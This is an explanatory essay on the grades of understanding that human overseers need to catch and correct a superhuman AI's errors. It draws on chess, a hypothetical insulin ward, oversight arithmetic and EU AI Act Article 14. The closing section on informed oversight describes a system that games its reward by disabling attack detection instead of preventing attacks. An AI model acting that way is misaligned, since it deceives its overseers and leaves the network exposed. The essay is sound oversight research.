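# How much people must understand a superhuman AI's output to correct it

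## What grades of understanding are there, and how is each tested?

A superhuman system is an AI system that performs a given task better than the best people. Chess programs reached that standard around the turn of the century and Go programs in 2016 and 2017. Players have learned a good deal from both by studying and imitating the programs' moves, and they often come to see why the moves worked. Overseeing such a system is a different job. An overseer is the person or group responsible for correction, which means noticing a wrong output or a fault in the system and stopping, replacing or repairing it in time. Whether people who learn from a system could also oversee it depends on which of several kinds of understanding they have.

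This vagueness causes practical problems. Explainable AI research tries to make AI systems understandable to people, but Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* that the field lacks a clear idea of what understanding a system means. They also argued that the demand for "sufficient understanding" in Article 14 of the proposed European AI Act is empty until someone settles who has to understand which aspect of the system, and for what purpose.

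For oversight, understanding can usefully be divided into five grades: appreciation, reproduction, prediction, error detection and failure anticipation. Chess illustrates them well because a move is a small, definite output and chess programs can score people's answers.

### What an engine is

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go and evaluates positions. A chess engine generates the possible moves from the current position, then the replies to them, then the replies to those, and scores the positions at the end of these lines. Scores are traditionally measured in pawns, though some engines give an expected result instead. In older engines, programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand (a queen is worth about nine pawns, an exposed king subtracts a set amount). In most current ones, a neural network trained on a very large number of positions produces the score. The engine then works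 backwards, assuming that each side picks its best reply. Say White has two candidate moves. After move A, Black's possible replies lead to positions worth +0.6 and +0.1 to White; after move B, +0.9 and −2.0. Black will pick the lower number each time, so A scores +0.1 and B scores −2.0, and the engine plays A.

Researchers use these scores as an answer key. If the best available move scores +0.8 and the player's move scores −0.4, the player's move was 1.2 pawns worse. This practice is reasonable because a modern engine is far stronger than any person and scores a position in seconds, and anyone can repeat the check. But the score is normally an estimate. Complete databases of the true result of every position exist only for endings with seven or fewer pieces. An engine also cannot provide the answer key for a test of whether people catch that same engine's mistakes, because it scored its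 move highest when it chose it. Such a test needs a more accurate key, such as scores from the same engine with far more time, scores from a stronger engine, or one of the databases.

### The five grades in a chess game

Suppose a good club player watches a chess engine, playing White, push a pawn along the edge of the board towards the corner where Black's king sits. The move makes no immediate threat. Fifteen moves later, the pawn has taken away the king's escape squares and White gives checkmate.

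Appreciation is seeing why an output is good after someone has shown or explained it, or after events have confirmed it. To test it, the examiner plays through the game with the player and asks why the pawn move was strong. A fluent answer is weak evidence, because the player may be repeating a commentator. Speith and colleagues recommend asking people to reformulate an explanation and to answer questions about altered cases. In chess, the examiner can alter the case by moving Black's king to the other side of the board, then ask whether the pawn move still makes sense.

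Reproduction means producing the output, or a similar one in a new case, without seeing the answer. Here the examiner sets up new positions and asks for the best move. Pushing the edge pawn should be the best move in some positions and a mistake in others that look similar, so that a player who has only learned to push edge pawns doesn't get full marks. The examiner also needs a score from before the lesson to tell what the player learned from the engine. Google DeepMind's study of grandmasters and the chess program AlphaZero tested this grade, and is probably the best-known evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system.

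Prediction is saying what the system will choose before it chooses. The examiner stops the game and has the player write down the engine's next move. Easy positions inflate the score, since anyone can guess that a player who has just lost a knight will take one back. The informative positions are those where the engine departs from what players of that strength would do. The examiner gives marks for the engine's actual move, even if it is a poor one, which distinguishes prediction from reproduction. The same test exists for language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a study with 28 student volunteers that tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helps people predict what it will answer next.

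Error detection is the ability to tell that an output is wrong before its consequences show it. To test it, the examiner takes a run of engine moves, swaps a few for bad ones, and asks the player to flag the bad moves without seeing how the game continued. The examiner measures both the share of bad moves flagged and the share of good moves flagged by mistake, because a player who flagged every move would catch all the bad ones. A flag is also less likely to be right when errors are rare. Suppose a player flags 80% of bad moves and 10% of good ones. If 100 of 1,000 moves are bad, the player raises 170 flags, of which 80 are right. If only 10 are bad, the player raises 107 flags, of which 8 are right. A test with many planted errors can therefore make a person look much more useful than they would be when checking a system that seldom errs.

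Testers still have to plant errors because, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) explains, if the system is nearly always right, people who accept every answer are nearly always right too, and their scores don't show whether they evaluated anything. The study therefore fixes the AI's accuracy in advance.

Failure anticipation is naming beforehand the kind of case in which the system will go wrong, without a particular output to assess. The player might write down that the engine will overrate White's chances when the pawns have locked together and no piece can break through. The examiner then gathers positions of that kind and comparable positions without the locked pawns, runs the engine on both sets, and has a stronger judge count the errors in each. The player must write the forecast before the engine runs, because almost any failure looks foreseeable afterwards.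 This works like preregistration, which Heck (2026) recommends to scientists in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* as a way to expose false confidence in their explanations.

Verification means using a check to establish that an output is correct. A person can do this at any grade of understanding, or with none. A beginner who looks up a five-piece chess ending in a database has verified the result but may have no idea why it holds. Engineers routinely rely on such checks. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) notes that aircraft makers test wing designs in wind tunnels because they are unwilling to trust the equations alone.

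### Understanding as a set of abilities

Defining understanding by what a person can do has support in philosophy. In a 2016 paper, Alison Hills listed the abilities of someone who understands why something is so. They can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also infer the fact from the reason and supply the reason for the fact, and do both in similar but not identical cases. A person who has only memorised the explanation can do very little of this.

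Hills's list fits appreciation and reproduction closely. A player who grasps why the pawn push worked can explain it, and can see when the same features make the same move good in a new position. The list fits error detection less well. A person can understand why a move is good only if it is good, and the overseer is still trying to establish whether it is. The nearest ability on the list is inferring the fact from the reason. A player who knows which features make the push strong may become suspicious when the engine pushes the pawn and those features are missing. That helps only if the player knows every reason such a push can be strong, and a superhuman engine may have found one that no person has noticed.

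The philosopher of science Henk de Regt bases his account of understanding on scientific practice. As Speith and colleagues summarise it, scientists who understand a phenomenon can make predictions about it, construct models of it, and use a model to control its behaviour. De Regt emphasises getting things right about cases that have not happened yet. If the phenomenon is an engine, someone who understood it in this way could predict roughly how it will treat a type of position without running it. If the engine handles that type badly, the prediction is also failure anticipation.

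Speith and colleagues drew on philosophy, psychology, education research and computer science to identify six clusters of abilities. Their running example is an AI system that ranks job applicants, including one called April, for a hiring manager.

| Ability | In the hiring example | Nearest counterpart among the grades |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | The manager reads the output as a rank: April is tenth | None; the chess player needs it to read the engine's moves and scores |
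| Assessing | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate | Error detection |
| Predicting | A consultant expects the system to rank April well | Prediction |
| Intervening | April tailors her application; a developer changes the system to make it fairer | The repair part of correction |
| Explaining | Someone names the inputs that drove the rank, or describes the whole decision process | Appreciation, in part |
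| Designing | A developer specifies the parts of a system and how they meet its requirements | None |

The match is imperfect because explaining, in their sense, concerns which of the system's inputs and internal steps produced this rank, while appreciation concerns why the move is good chess. A player can give an excellent account of the edge pawn and know nothing about the neural network that scored it. Conversely, Speith and colleagues note that a person without domain knowledge may be able to explain an output but not to assess whether it was appropriate. Their top cluster also requires a deep understanding of the system. Training a neural network does not count as designing it, because the people who train it cannot specify how it does what it does, so even the makers of a strong engine may lack that ability.

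Failure anticipation has no cluster of its own, but one of the paper's cases comes close. To find out whether the hiring system is fair overall, an external auditor, Sam, must assess statistical properties of its past behaviour and reliably predict that future outputs will stay within the chosen standard of fairness. April, who wants to know only whether her own rejection was fair, needs much less understanding.

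### Whether the grades form a ladder

Passing a test of a high grade of understanding doesn't show that a person has the lower ones, so a researcher who shows that people predict an engine well must still test whether they can detect its errors. Speith and colleagues draw their clusters of abilities as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, then assessing, then predicting, then intervening and explaining side by side, and designing on top. They mean it as a rough guide to difficulty, because the setting affects how hard each ability is to acquire, and they say that a person can have a higher ability without those below it.

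People can have one of these abilities without another. In the 1690s Isaac Newton had to say which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Shiffrin and colleagues recount that he calculated the right answer properly, but that his verbal explanation would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. People can also predict an output without being able to judge it. They can learn to predict a system from its inputs and outputs alone, with no knowledge of how it works. A player who has seen thousands of a chess engine's games may be sure that it will take an undefended pawn but have no view on whether taking it is wise. Conversely, as Speith and colleagues point out, people can notice that an output is inadequate without having been able to predict it. A club player who could never guess the engine's moves will still see that it has just left its queen where a pawn can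 take it.

A person can also anticipate failures without being able to detect them. Someone may know that a chess engine misjudges locked positions, yet be unable to tell whether its score for a particular one is wrong. They still benefit from knowing when to be careful.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports an experiment that tested people's understanding of a prediction model separately from their ability to recognise where the model was weak. They got about 48% right on understanding, where guessing would give 20%, and about 33% on error detection, where guessing would give 17%. That is about a third of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on understanding, and about a fifth on error detection. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the grades of understanding, and the averages don't show whether the same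 people did well on both. The experiment shows that a single study can test the two abilities separately. However, the participants' own predictions were better than the model's, so it leaves open what happens when the model predicts better than the people.

### Assessing output better than one's own

Assessing sits low in the pyramid because, in both examples, the assessor can tell right from wrong at least as well as the machine can. Anyone can recognise a human being, so anyone can see the fault when an image classifier labels one as a gorilla. In the hiring case, the assessor may need information about how the system reached its result, but the standard that protected attributes should not drive the decision comes from outside the system.

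A club player checking a chess engine's moves knows that the goal is to win, but in the middle of a game they have to rely on their own judgement of the position, which is worse than the engine's. A move that looks wrong to them may be a mistake, or it may be better than any move they can see. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 positions with one best move each. The engine finds it in 990 and the player in 600, and their errors are independent. A player who overruled the engine at every disagreement would correct about 6 of its errors and replace about 396 of its correct moves with wrong ones.

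So the player learns very little from disagreement alone. The player can still detect an error with a reason that does not rest on their general judgement. If the engine's move allows a forced sequence that wins its queen, the player can work through the sequence, and the engine's strength no longer matters. Judging is then far easier than producing, because one good reply shows that a move loses, while finding the best move means comparing it with all the others. A much weaker assessor can still catch faults of this sort. Faults are harder to catch when the damage appears thirty moves later and no short line demonstrates it, because the player is again comparing a weaker judgement with a stronger one. Assessing keeps its low place in the pyramid only for errors that have a short demonstration or that violate a standard the assessor can apply independently.

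A fair test of the hard case depends on who takes part. People who can solve the problem themselves can check the answer without the explanation, and people who know nothing of the subject can't engage with the explanation at all. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* therefore targets people with enough background in a subject such as physics or mathematics to follow an explanation but too little to verify the answer. Participants who said they knew the answer at once had to give it before seeing the AI's. An overseer of a superhuman system is in much the same position as the people this study targets, except that no one better able to verify the answer could be found.

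### Why felt understanding is a poor measure

Asking people how well they understand something is much easier than building any of these tests, but their answers are a poor guide to their abilities. The standard demonstration is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

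People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain than after. They overestimated it more for causal mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices. The reason for the drop is less certain, because trying to explain a zipper also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand snow. Part of the drop may come from a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap, but either way the first rating was a poor guide to what people understood.

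One suspected cause is that people answer an easier question than the one asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list other causes, including that being able to name a thing's parts feels like knowing how it works, and that explanations have no obvious end point. A chess player who can call the pawn push "a kingside attack" may therefore feel that they understand the move, with no clear sign that their explanation is incomplete.

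Chromik and colleagues also tested the illusion on explanations of an AI system. Their participants, most of whom had little practical knowledge of AI, saw loan applications with a model's estimate of the risk of default, and coloured cells that showed how far each fact about the borrower had pushed the estimate up or down. In the online part, with 107 people, participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 out of 7 after they saw these explanations. The rating changed little after they wrote out how the model worked (4.61) and after they answered eight questions about what it would predict (4.63), but it fell to 3.64 after they saw their scores. On average, they answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

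The questions tested prediction, and people did badly without noticing. A second group of 40, who worked with a moderator present and took longer, did lower their ratings after writing the explanation, from 4.60 to 3.95, but scored hardly better, at 2.85. These were lay people and a small model with seven inputs, so the figures do not carry over to experts working with a strong engine. The result is still worrying for oversight, because the online group lowered their ratings in response to their marks, and someone overseeing a superhuman system may wait a long time for marks or never get them.

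Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extended the worry from individuals to whole fields. They argue that scientists have reasons to trust AI tools as they would trust a knowledgeable colleague: the tools seem objective, handle more data than a person can, and give the simple, quantitative answers that people find satisfying. This trust can lead scientists to mistake what the tool can do for what they themselves understand. For instance, an accurate model of a phenomenon may bear little relation to the process that produced the data, yet its users may still feel that they can explain the phenomenon. Messeri and Crockett add two illusions at the level of the field. Researchers may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring those that suit AI tools, and they may believe that the tools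 have no standpoint of their own. Messeri and Crockett warn of a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less", and they do not expect better models to solve the problem.

They offer an argument, not an experiment, and some of the evidence they cite has since become less clear. They cite work showing that people who hear that scientists understand a phenomenon report understanding it better themselves, even without being given an explanation. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* reports the effect in four experiments, and *You Understand, So I Understand* replicated it, with average self-ratings of 3.11 when the scientist understood and 2.70 when the scientist did not. Neither comparison includes people who heard nothing about the scientists. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* added that group in three experiments with 1,080 participants. Hearing that experts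 understood made no difference, but hearing that experts did not understand lowered the ratings. So these studies may not have measured borrowed confidence, though people's ratings of their own understanding were still affected by what they heard about the experts' understanding.

Two 2026 papers report more direct tests with AI tools. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) had 85 people work through two learning tasks with differently designed chatbots. With the ordinary chatbot, people had a high sense of understanding but the lowest measured learning of any design. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, that used reasoning problems like those in law school admission tests. In the smaller experiment, access to a language model raised scores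 by about 3 points, while people overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Overconfidence about results is not quite the same as an illusion of understanding, but the findings are consistent, since people's self-knowledge did not improve with their output.

Studies that collect only self-reports are hard to interpret. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding AI-written text to visual explanations of a model raised people's perceived understanding and trust. Both could have risen whether or not people gained any ability. For this reason, Speith and colleagues would exclude self-reports from evaluations.

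Interviews with doctoral students in *Cognitive offloading and metacognitive calibration in generative AI-mediated doctoral learning* show how people can discover that they understand less than they thought. A philosophy student had read an AI-written paragraph so fluent that the concept seemed clear, but later tried to reproduce the reasoning and could only repeat the wording: "I could not reconstruct the argument in my own language." Eleftheriou and colleagues designed a chatbot that produced a similar correction. One version, which used what they call future-self explanations, demanded more mental effort and brought people's sense of understanding closest to their actual understanding. Another, which gave guided hints, produced the largest gains in learning.

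## Which grade does correction require?

Correction takes several steps, which require different grades of understanding, and some require none. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, choose what to do instead and act before it is too late. If the fault is likely to recur, someone also has to repair the system. An overseer who manages one of these steps may fail at the next.

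In a hypothetical hospital ward, an AI system sets insulin doses more accurately than the best specialists. Nurses give the doses, and a doctor oversees the system. Too much insulin can push a patient's blood sugar dangerously low. One afternoon the system orders three times the dose a patient needs.

### The steps of correction

Noticing the overdose in advance takes error detection, which is hard for the doctor because the system normally judges doses better than they do. But a threefold overdose may break a rule the doctor can apply without matching the system's judgement, such as a maximum dose for a given body weight. The doctor may also see that someone typed in the wrong weight, which makes the order suspect however good the system is. If these checks fail, the next blood test will still show the problem. Noticing an error by its consequences needs no grade of understanding, but it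 helps only if somebody measures the consequences while the harm is still reversible.

Failure anticipation can replace noticing. If the doctor knows that the system does badly with patients who have kidney disease, they can dose all those patients another way without judging any of the system's orders. But they also give up the orders the system would have got right for that group.

How precisely the doctor must locate the fault depends on what they plan to do about it. They can withhold a dose if they know which one is wrong, but repairing the system requires someone to know why it was wrong. The record may have held the wrong weight, the training data may have included too few patients of this kind, or the developers may have set the wrong target for blood sugar. People can often find the cause by experiment. If the doctor corrects the weight and the dose stays just as high, the weight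 was not the cause. Someone who can predict what the system normally does with a given patient will also recognise a departure sooner.

A fault is harder to locate when a system takes many actions in a row. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. Such agents decide for themselves how to pursue a goal that a user sets. Passi and Singh warn that because agents act quickly and across many systems at once, a small mistake can cascade through a workflow. By the time someone finds altered data or deleted files, the faulty action may be many steps back.

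Choosing a fallback requires reproduction only if the overseer has to supply the right answer personally. The ward might have a printed dosing chart that is less accurate than the system but safe for most patients, and the doctor can use it without knowing the best dose. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an extreme case in a simulated grid, where an agent's usual route to its goal ran through lava. The simulated overseer did not know the goal, and when it intervened, it picked at random among the moves that avoided immediate danger. The agent still learned to ask for help near the lava, and the overseer learned to step in there. This was a toy problem with a cooperative agent, and the overseer could recognise lava, whereas recognising danger may be the hard part in practice. But it shows that choosing a safe fallback can require far less knowledge than choosing the best action.

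Acting in time requires no particular grade of understanding, but the overseer must be able to reach that understanding before it is too late to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a factory overseer who realises that a robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, and so as potentially effective oversight. An overseer who needed an hour's analysis to find the same danger would be too late. Failure anticipation helps here because the overseer does the thinking beforehand. The doctor who already distrusts the system's doses for kidney patients, for example, needs only seconds to act.

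Repair comes closest to requiring failure anticipation, although the overseer can learn from a failure that has already happened. One wrong dose is not enough to repair the system. Someone has to identify the kind of case it came from, collect more cases of that kind with their right answers, retrain the system, test it on further cases that were not used in training, and check that it has not become worse at something else. The right answers may come from a person who can reproduce them, from a verification procedure, or from waiting for the outcome. On the ward, later blood tests show which doses were too high, even if no doctor could have told at the time.

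### Stopping, replacing and repairing

An overseer who cannot do all of this may still be able to do part of it. Each of the three main interventions requires the overseer to establish something different first.

| Intervention | What the overseer must establish | Grade needed | Cost of intervening wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | That it is doing worse than the fallback, or may soon do something intolerable | None if records of results show it; failure anticipation if the stop must come before any harm | Every good output is lost until the restart |
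| Replace one output | Which output is wrong, and that the fallback is likely to be better | Error detection, or verification in its place | One good output is lost |
| Retrain or redesign the system | What kind of case goes wrong, and that the new version handles it | Failure anticipation, plus a source of right answers | The new version may have new faults |

Stopping can require the least understanding because the evidence for it can be statistical. Suppose dangerously low blood sugar normally follows 2 in 100 insulin doses, but this week it follows 8 in 100. The doctor has good reason to switch to the printed chart, even without knowing which doses were wrong or why. The doctor does need a safe fallback like the chart, because stopping all orders would harm patients who depend on insulin.

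Retraining and redesign also require different amounts of understanding. Developers can retrain a neural network on corrected examples without knowing how it represents the problem, and then measure whether its behaviour has improved. They can redesign the equipment around it with even less understanding, for instance by adding a fixed maximum dose that the network cannot exceed. Changing the network's internal workings directly would require understanding that even its developers may lack.

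### How good an overseer has to be

Simple arithmetic shows how much error detection is enough for replacing single outputs. The model below illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Let *p* be the probability that the system's output is right. The overseer rejects wrong outputs at rate *h* and right outputs at rate *f*. After a rejection, the fallback is right with probability *q*. Oversight gains something when the overseer rejects a wrong output and the fallback is right, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)*hq*. It loses something when the overseer rejects a right output and the fallback is wrong, which happens with probability *pf*(1 − *q*). In the remaining cases, the result is as right or as wrong as it would have been anyway. The change in accuracy is therefore

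(1 − *p*)*hq* − *pf*(1 − *q*).

Suppose the ward's system is right 90% of the time, the doctor rejects 60% of wrong doses and 5% of right ones, and the chart is right half the time. Of 1,000 doses, 100 are wrong. The doctor rejects 60 of them, and the chart corrects 30 of those. The doctor also rejects 45 of the 900 right doses, and the chart gives the wrong dose in about 22 of those cases. Accuracy rises by a little under one percentage point.

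If the same doctor reviews a system that is right 99% of the time, only 10 of 1,000 doses are wrong. The doctor rejects 6 of these, and the chart corrects 3. The doctor also rejects about 50 of the 990 right doses, and the chart gives a wrong dose for about 25 of them. Accuracy falls from 99% to about 96.8%. The doctor is as good at the job as before, but because the system is better, the review that used to raise accuracy now lowers it.

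An overseer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones rejects both at the same rate, so *h* = *f* and the formula reduces to *h*(*q* − *p*). If the system is better than the fallback, this overseer lowers accuracy, and each additional rejection lowers it further. Rejecting a tenth of the doses at random on the second ward would lower accuracy by 4.9 points.

Rearranging the formula gives the standard that a useful overseer has to meet:

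*h*/*f* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *q*)/*q*].

If the fallback is right half the time, the overseer of a system that is right 90% of the time must be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. If the system is right 99% of the time, that ratio must exceed 99. The table shows the highest tolerable rate of needless rejection for an overseer who catches 60% of errors.

| System is right | Limit on *f* if the fallback is right 50% of the time | Limit on *f* if the fallback is right 90% of the time |
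|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

A better fallback therefore helps as much as a much sharper overseer. Raising the fallback's chance of being right from 50% to 90% raises the limit ninefold, without the overseer having to understand anything more. One possible fallback is to resample, which means running the system again. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) mentions resampling suspicious outputs, blocking them and rolling them back among the safeguards developers can add. If the error was a random slip, a second attempt is about as likely to be right as any other output, so *q* is close to *p*. If the system gets this kind of case wrong every time, resampling doesn't help.

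Sterz and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which the system uses a method called conformal prediction to propose a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the decision goes ahead automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them, and the shortlist limits the damage that a weaker judgement can do. For certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people with a free choice.

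The overseer can also send rejected outputs to a slower but reliable check. On the 99% ward, a doctor who flagged 60% of wrong doses and 10% of right ones would flag 105 doses in 1,000. If a laboratory test could settle each flag before the nurse gave the dose, the ward would catch 6 of the 10 errors, and the right doses that were flagged would be delayed but not lost. In mathematics, programs that check formal proofs can play this role for any result written in the required form.

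### When errors are disasters

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, which is often unreasonable. A fatal overdose is much worse than a dose that leaves a patient's blood sugar slightly high for an afternoon. Suppose that correcting a wrong output does 100 times as much good as a needless rejection does harm when the fallback turns out to be wrong. The first term of the formula is then multiplied by 100. For a system that is right 99% of the time, with *h* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.5, the limit on *f* rises from 0.6% to about 61%, so even a poor detector can be well worth using against rare disasters.

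The limit of 61% is slightly higher than the rate at which this overseer catches real errors, so even someone who rejected outputs at random would just about pass. This happens because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, and the weight of 100 cancels the difference. At that weight, the ward would do about as well abandoning the system and using the chart for everyone as it would accepting every output, so the doctor should be compared with both alternatives. Counting a needless loss as one unit, a doctor who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of right doses gains about 250 units per 1,000 doses over accepting everything. Using the chart every time gains only 5. Almost all of the doctor's benefit comes from the ability to tell right doses from wrong ones, even though that ability is modest.

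The result also depends on how many errors are disastrous. If only one in 100 of the system's errors is disastrous and the rest count as ordinary mistakes, the limit on *f* falls back to about 1.2%. But people may notice a tenfold overdose much more readily than a 10% one, so *h* may be higher for disastrous errors.

The model also simplifies by giving the fallback the same chance of success in every case. Real fallbacks often fail on the same difficult cases as the system, which lowers the gain. The worst arrangement is for the overseer to reject an output because they disagree with it and then substitute their own answer. If there is only one right answer, their own answer is wrong every time they reject a correct output. This is why the club player who overruled the chess engine at every disagreement did so badly.

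### What the law asks of an overseer

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in critical areas of education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

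Paragraph 4 lists what the system's provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Point (a) is to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor how it runs, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".
- Point (b) is to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.
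- Point (c) is "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output".
- Point (d) is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
- Point (e) is to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

Point (a) comes closest to failure anticipation and error detection. Interpreting an output may mean no more than reading it correctly, which Speith and colleagues place at the bottom of their pyramid. Points (d) and (e) cover replacing an output and stopping the system, but the list does not require the overseer to repair anything. It also sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors and no standard for the fallback. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, paragraph 5 also requires at least two competent people to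 verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

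The model shows a weakness in this approach. A doctor could know the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, read every dose correctly and have full power to override the system, and still lower the accuracy of a 99% accurate system by rejecting 5% of its correct doses. Article 14 partly addresses this because it aims to reduce risk, not to raise accuracy, so many needless rejections may be acceptable where the risk is grave. But justifying them requires measurement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators might test for compliance, from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the ward has a stop button and a training course, but only an empirical study could estimate *h* and *f*.

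Sterz and colleagues try to give the word "effective" in Article 14 a definite meaning. They start from the purpose of reducing risk and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives none.
- Epistemic access means that they know enough about their situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
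- Self-control means that they can decide on an action and carry it through. A person whose attention inevitably drifts during a dull shift lacks it.
- Fitting intentions means that they want to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour fails this condition.

On this account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. If a superhuman system recommends a wrong dose and nobody on the ward could have known it was wrong, the doctor is not morally responsible for failing to stop it, even if stopping wrong doses is part of the doctor's job.

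The four conditions fill gaps in Article 14. For example, Sterz and colleagues note that paragraph 4 mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both, as in the case of the mistyped body weight. The conditions also cover causes of failure other than poor understanding, such as exhaustion, time pressure, and a reporting duty that discourages people from overriding the system.

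However, the definition gives little help where understanding is the obstacle. It requires the overseer to know enough to reduce the risk, but it doesn't specify how much is enough when the system outperforms its overseer. Sterz and colleagues accept that their terms are vague but regard this as a strength, since different settings need different levels of knowledge. They also leave open how much effectiveness each setting requires. They report a more basic criticism, which is that developers build many AI systems because people make mistakes at the task, and then the same people become the overseers. Critics such as Ben Green want evidence that people can oversee these systems before the law relies on them to do so.

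The evidence Sterz and colleagues review is mixed. In some studies, people identified errors by automated systems, but in others they accepted wrong outputs or overrode accurate ones. Training that exposes people to a system's errors can help them catch later ones. Automation bias is most likely when a system is reliable, because it is then reasonable for people to turn their attention elsewhere. In the model, *h* may therefore fall as *p* rises, which is when the overseer most needs *h* to be high.

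### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding of a task that a person must keep to oversee an AI system that performs it. They divide this understanding into three capacities, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

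The first, which they call verification capacity, is the ability to challenge an output by finding unsupported steps or contradictions hidden by fluent language. This is close to error detection and differs from verification in the sense of a check that needs no understanding. The second is the ability to reconstruct the reasoning behind an output under time pressure and without the system's help, which combines parts of reproduction and explanation. The third, boundary awareness, is the ability to recognise when evidence is missing or the task has moved outside safe limits, and to stop or pass the case to someone else. It overlaps with failure anticipation.

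Lin and colleagues want institutions to test these capacities with the AI switched off. Programmers would diagnose planted bugs, and doctors would review patient charts containing planted errors and list the possible diagnoses. A programmer who has fallen below the threshold might respond to every bug by asking the AI to fix it. Institutions would repeat the tests, because Lin and colleagues think understanding decays when a system supplies finished answers and people stop constructing their own. This could happen even if the system never erred, and nobody would notice until an unusual case arrived. To slow the decay, Lin and colleagues suggest asking users to state their assumptions before seeing the AI's answer, though they recognise that people under time pressure may turn such prompts into box-ticking.

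This proposal is more specific than Article 14 and easier to test. Its main empirical claim is that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls below a critical level. Lin and colleagues support this claim with a theoretical argument and a schematic diagram, not an experiment. A gradual decline would also be dangerous, but regulators would then have no natural threshold to enforce.

Lin and colleagues say that the threshold does not require people to reconstruct the system's reasoning in full, but also that oversight depends on a person's being able to replicate that reasoning when the system is unavailable, contested or wrong. Their examples concern professionals who once had a skill and may lose it. With a superhuman system, nobody may ever have had the skill. In that case, if reconstruction is essential, nobody can oversee the system properly. Yet several of the interventions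 described above work without reconstruction. The doctor can enforce a maximum dose, switch to the chart when results deteriorate, or send a suspicious order to the laboratory.

Lin and colleagues say that when people cannot reach the threshold, the institution should redesign how people work with the system, narrow the human role or add a second reviewer, or move responsibility to a team able to exercise it. Blame should follow actual control, so it should fall on those who set up an impossible job rather than on the person who holds it. That advice remains sound even if the threshold is too strict, although for some superhuman systems there may be no team able enough.

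### Knowing what the system knows

The errors discussed so far have been accidents. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, posed what he calls the informed oversight problem for a harder case, in which the system learns from its overseer's approval. In one of his examples, a system defends a computer network and earns a high reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. It can earn that reward by preventing attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. An overseer who sees all the traffic on the network may be unable to tell which it did, because a sequence of bits can look harmless and still cause enormous damage.

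*Informed oversight* states the problem formally. An agent A chooses an action *y*, and an overseer B gives the action a score, B(*y*). The score should estimate the action's true value, U(*y*), as well as anyone could with all of A's information. If A has relevant information that B lacks, A may choose an action that B scores highly even though A's information shows it is bad.

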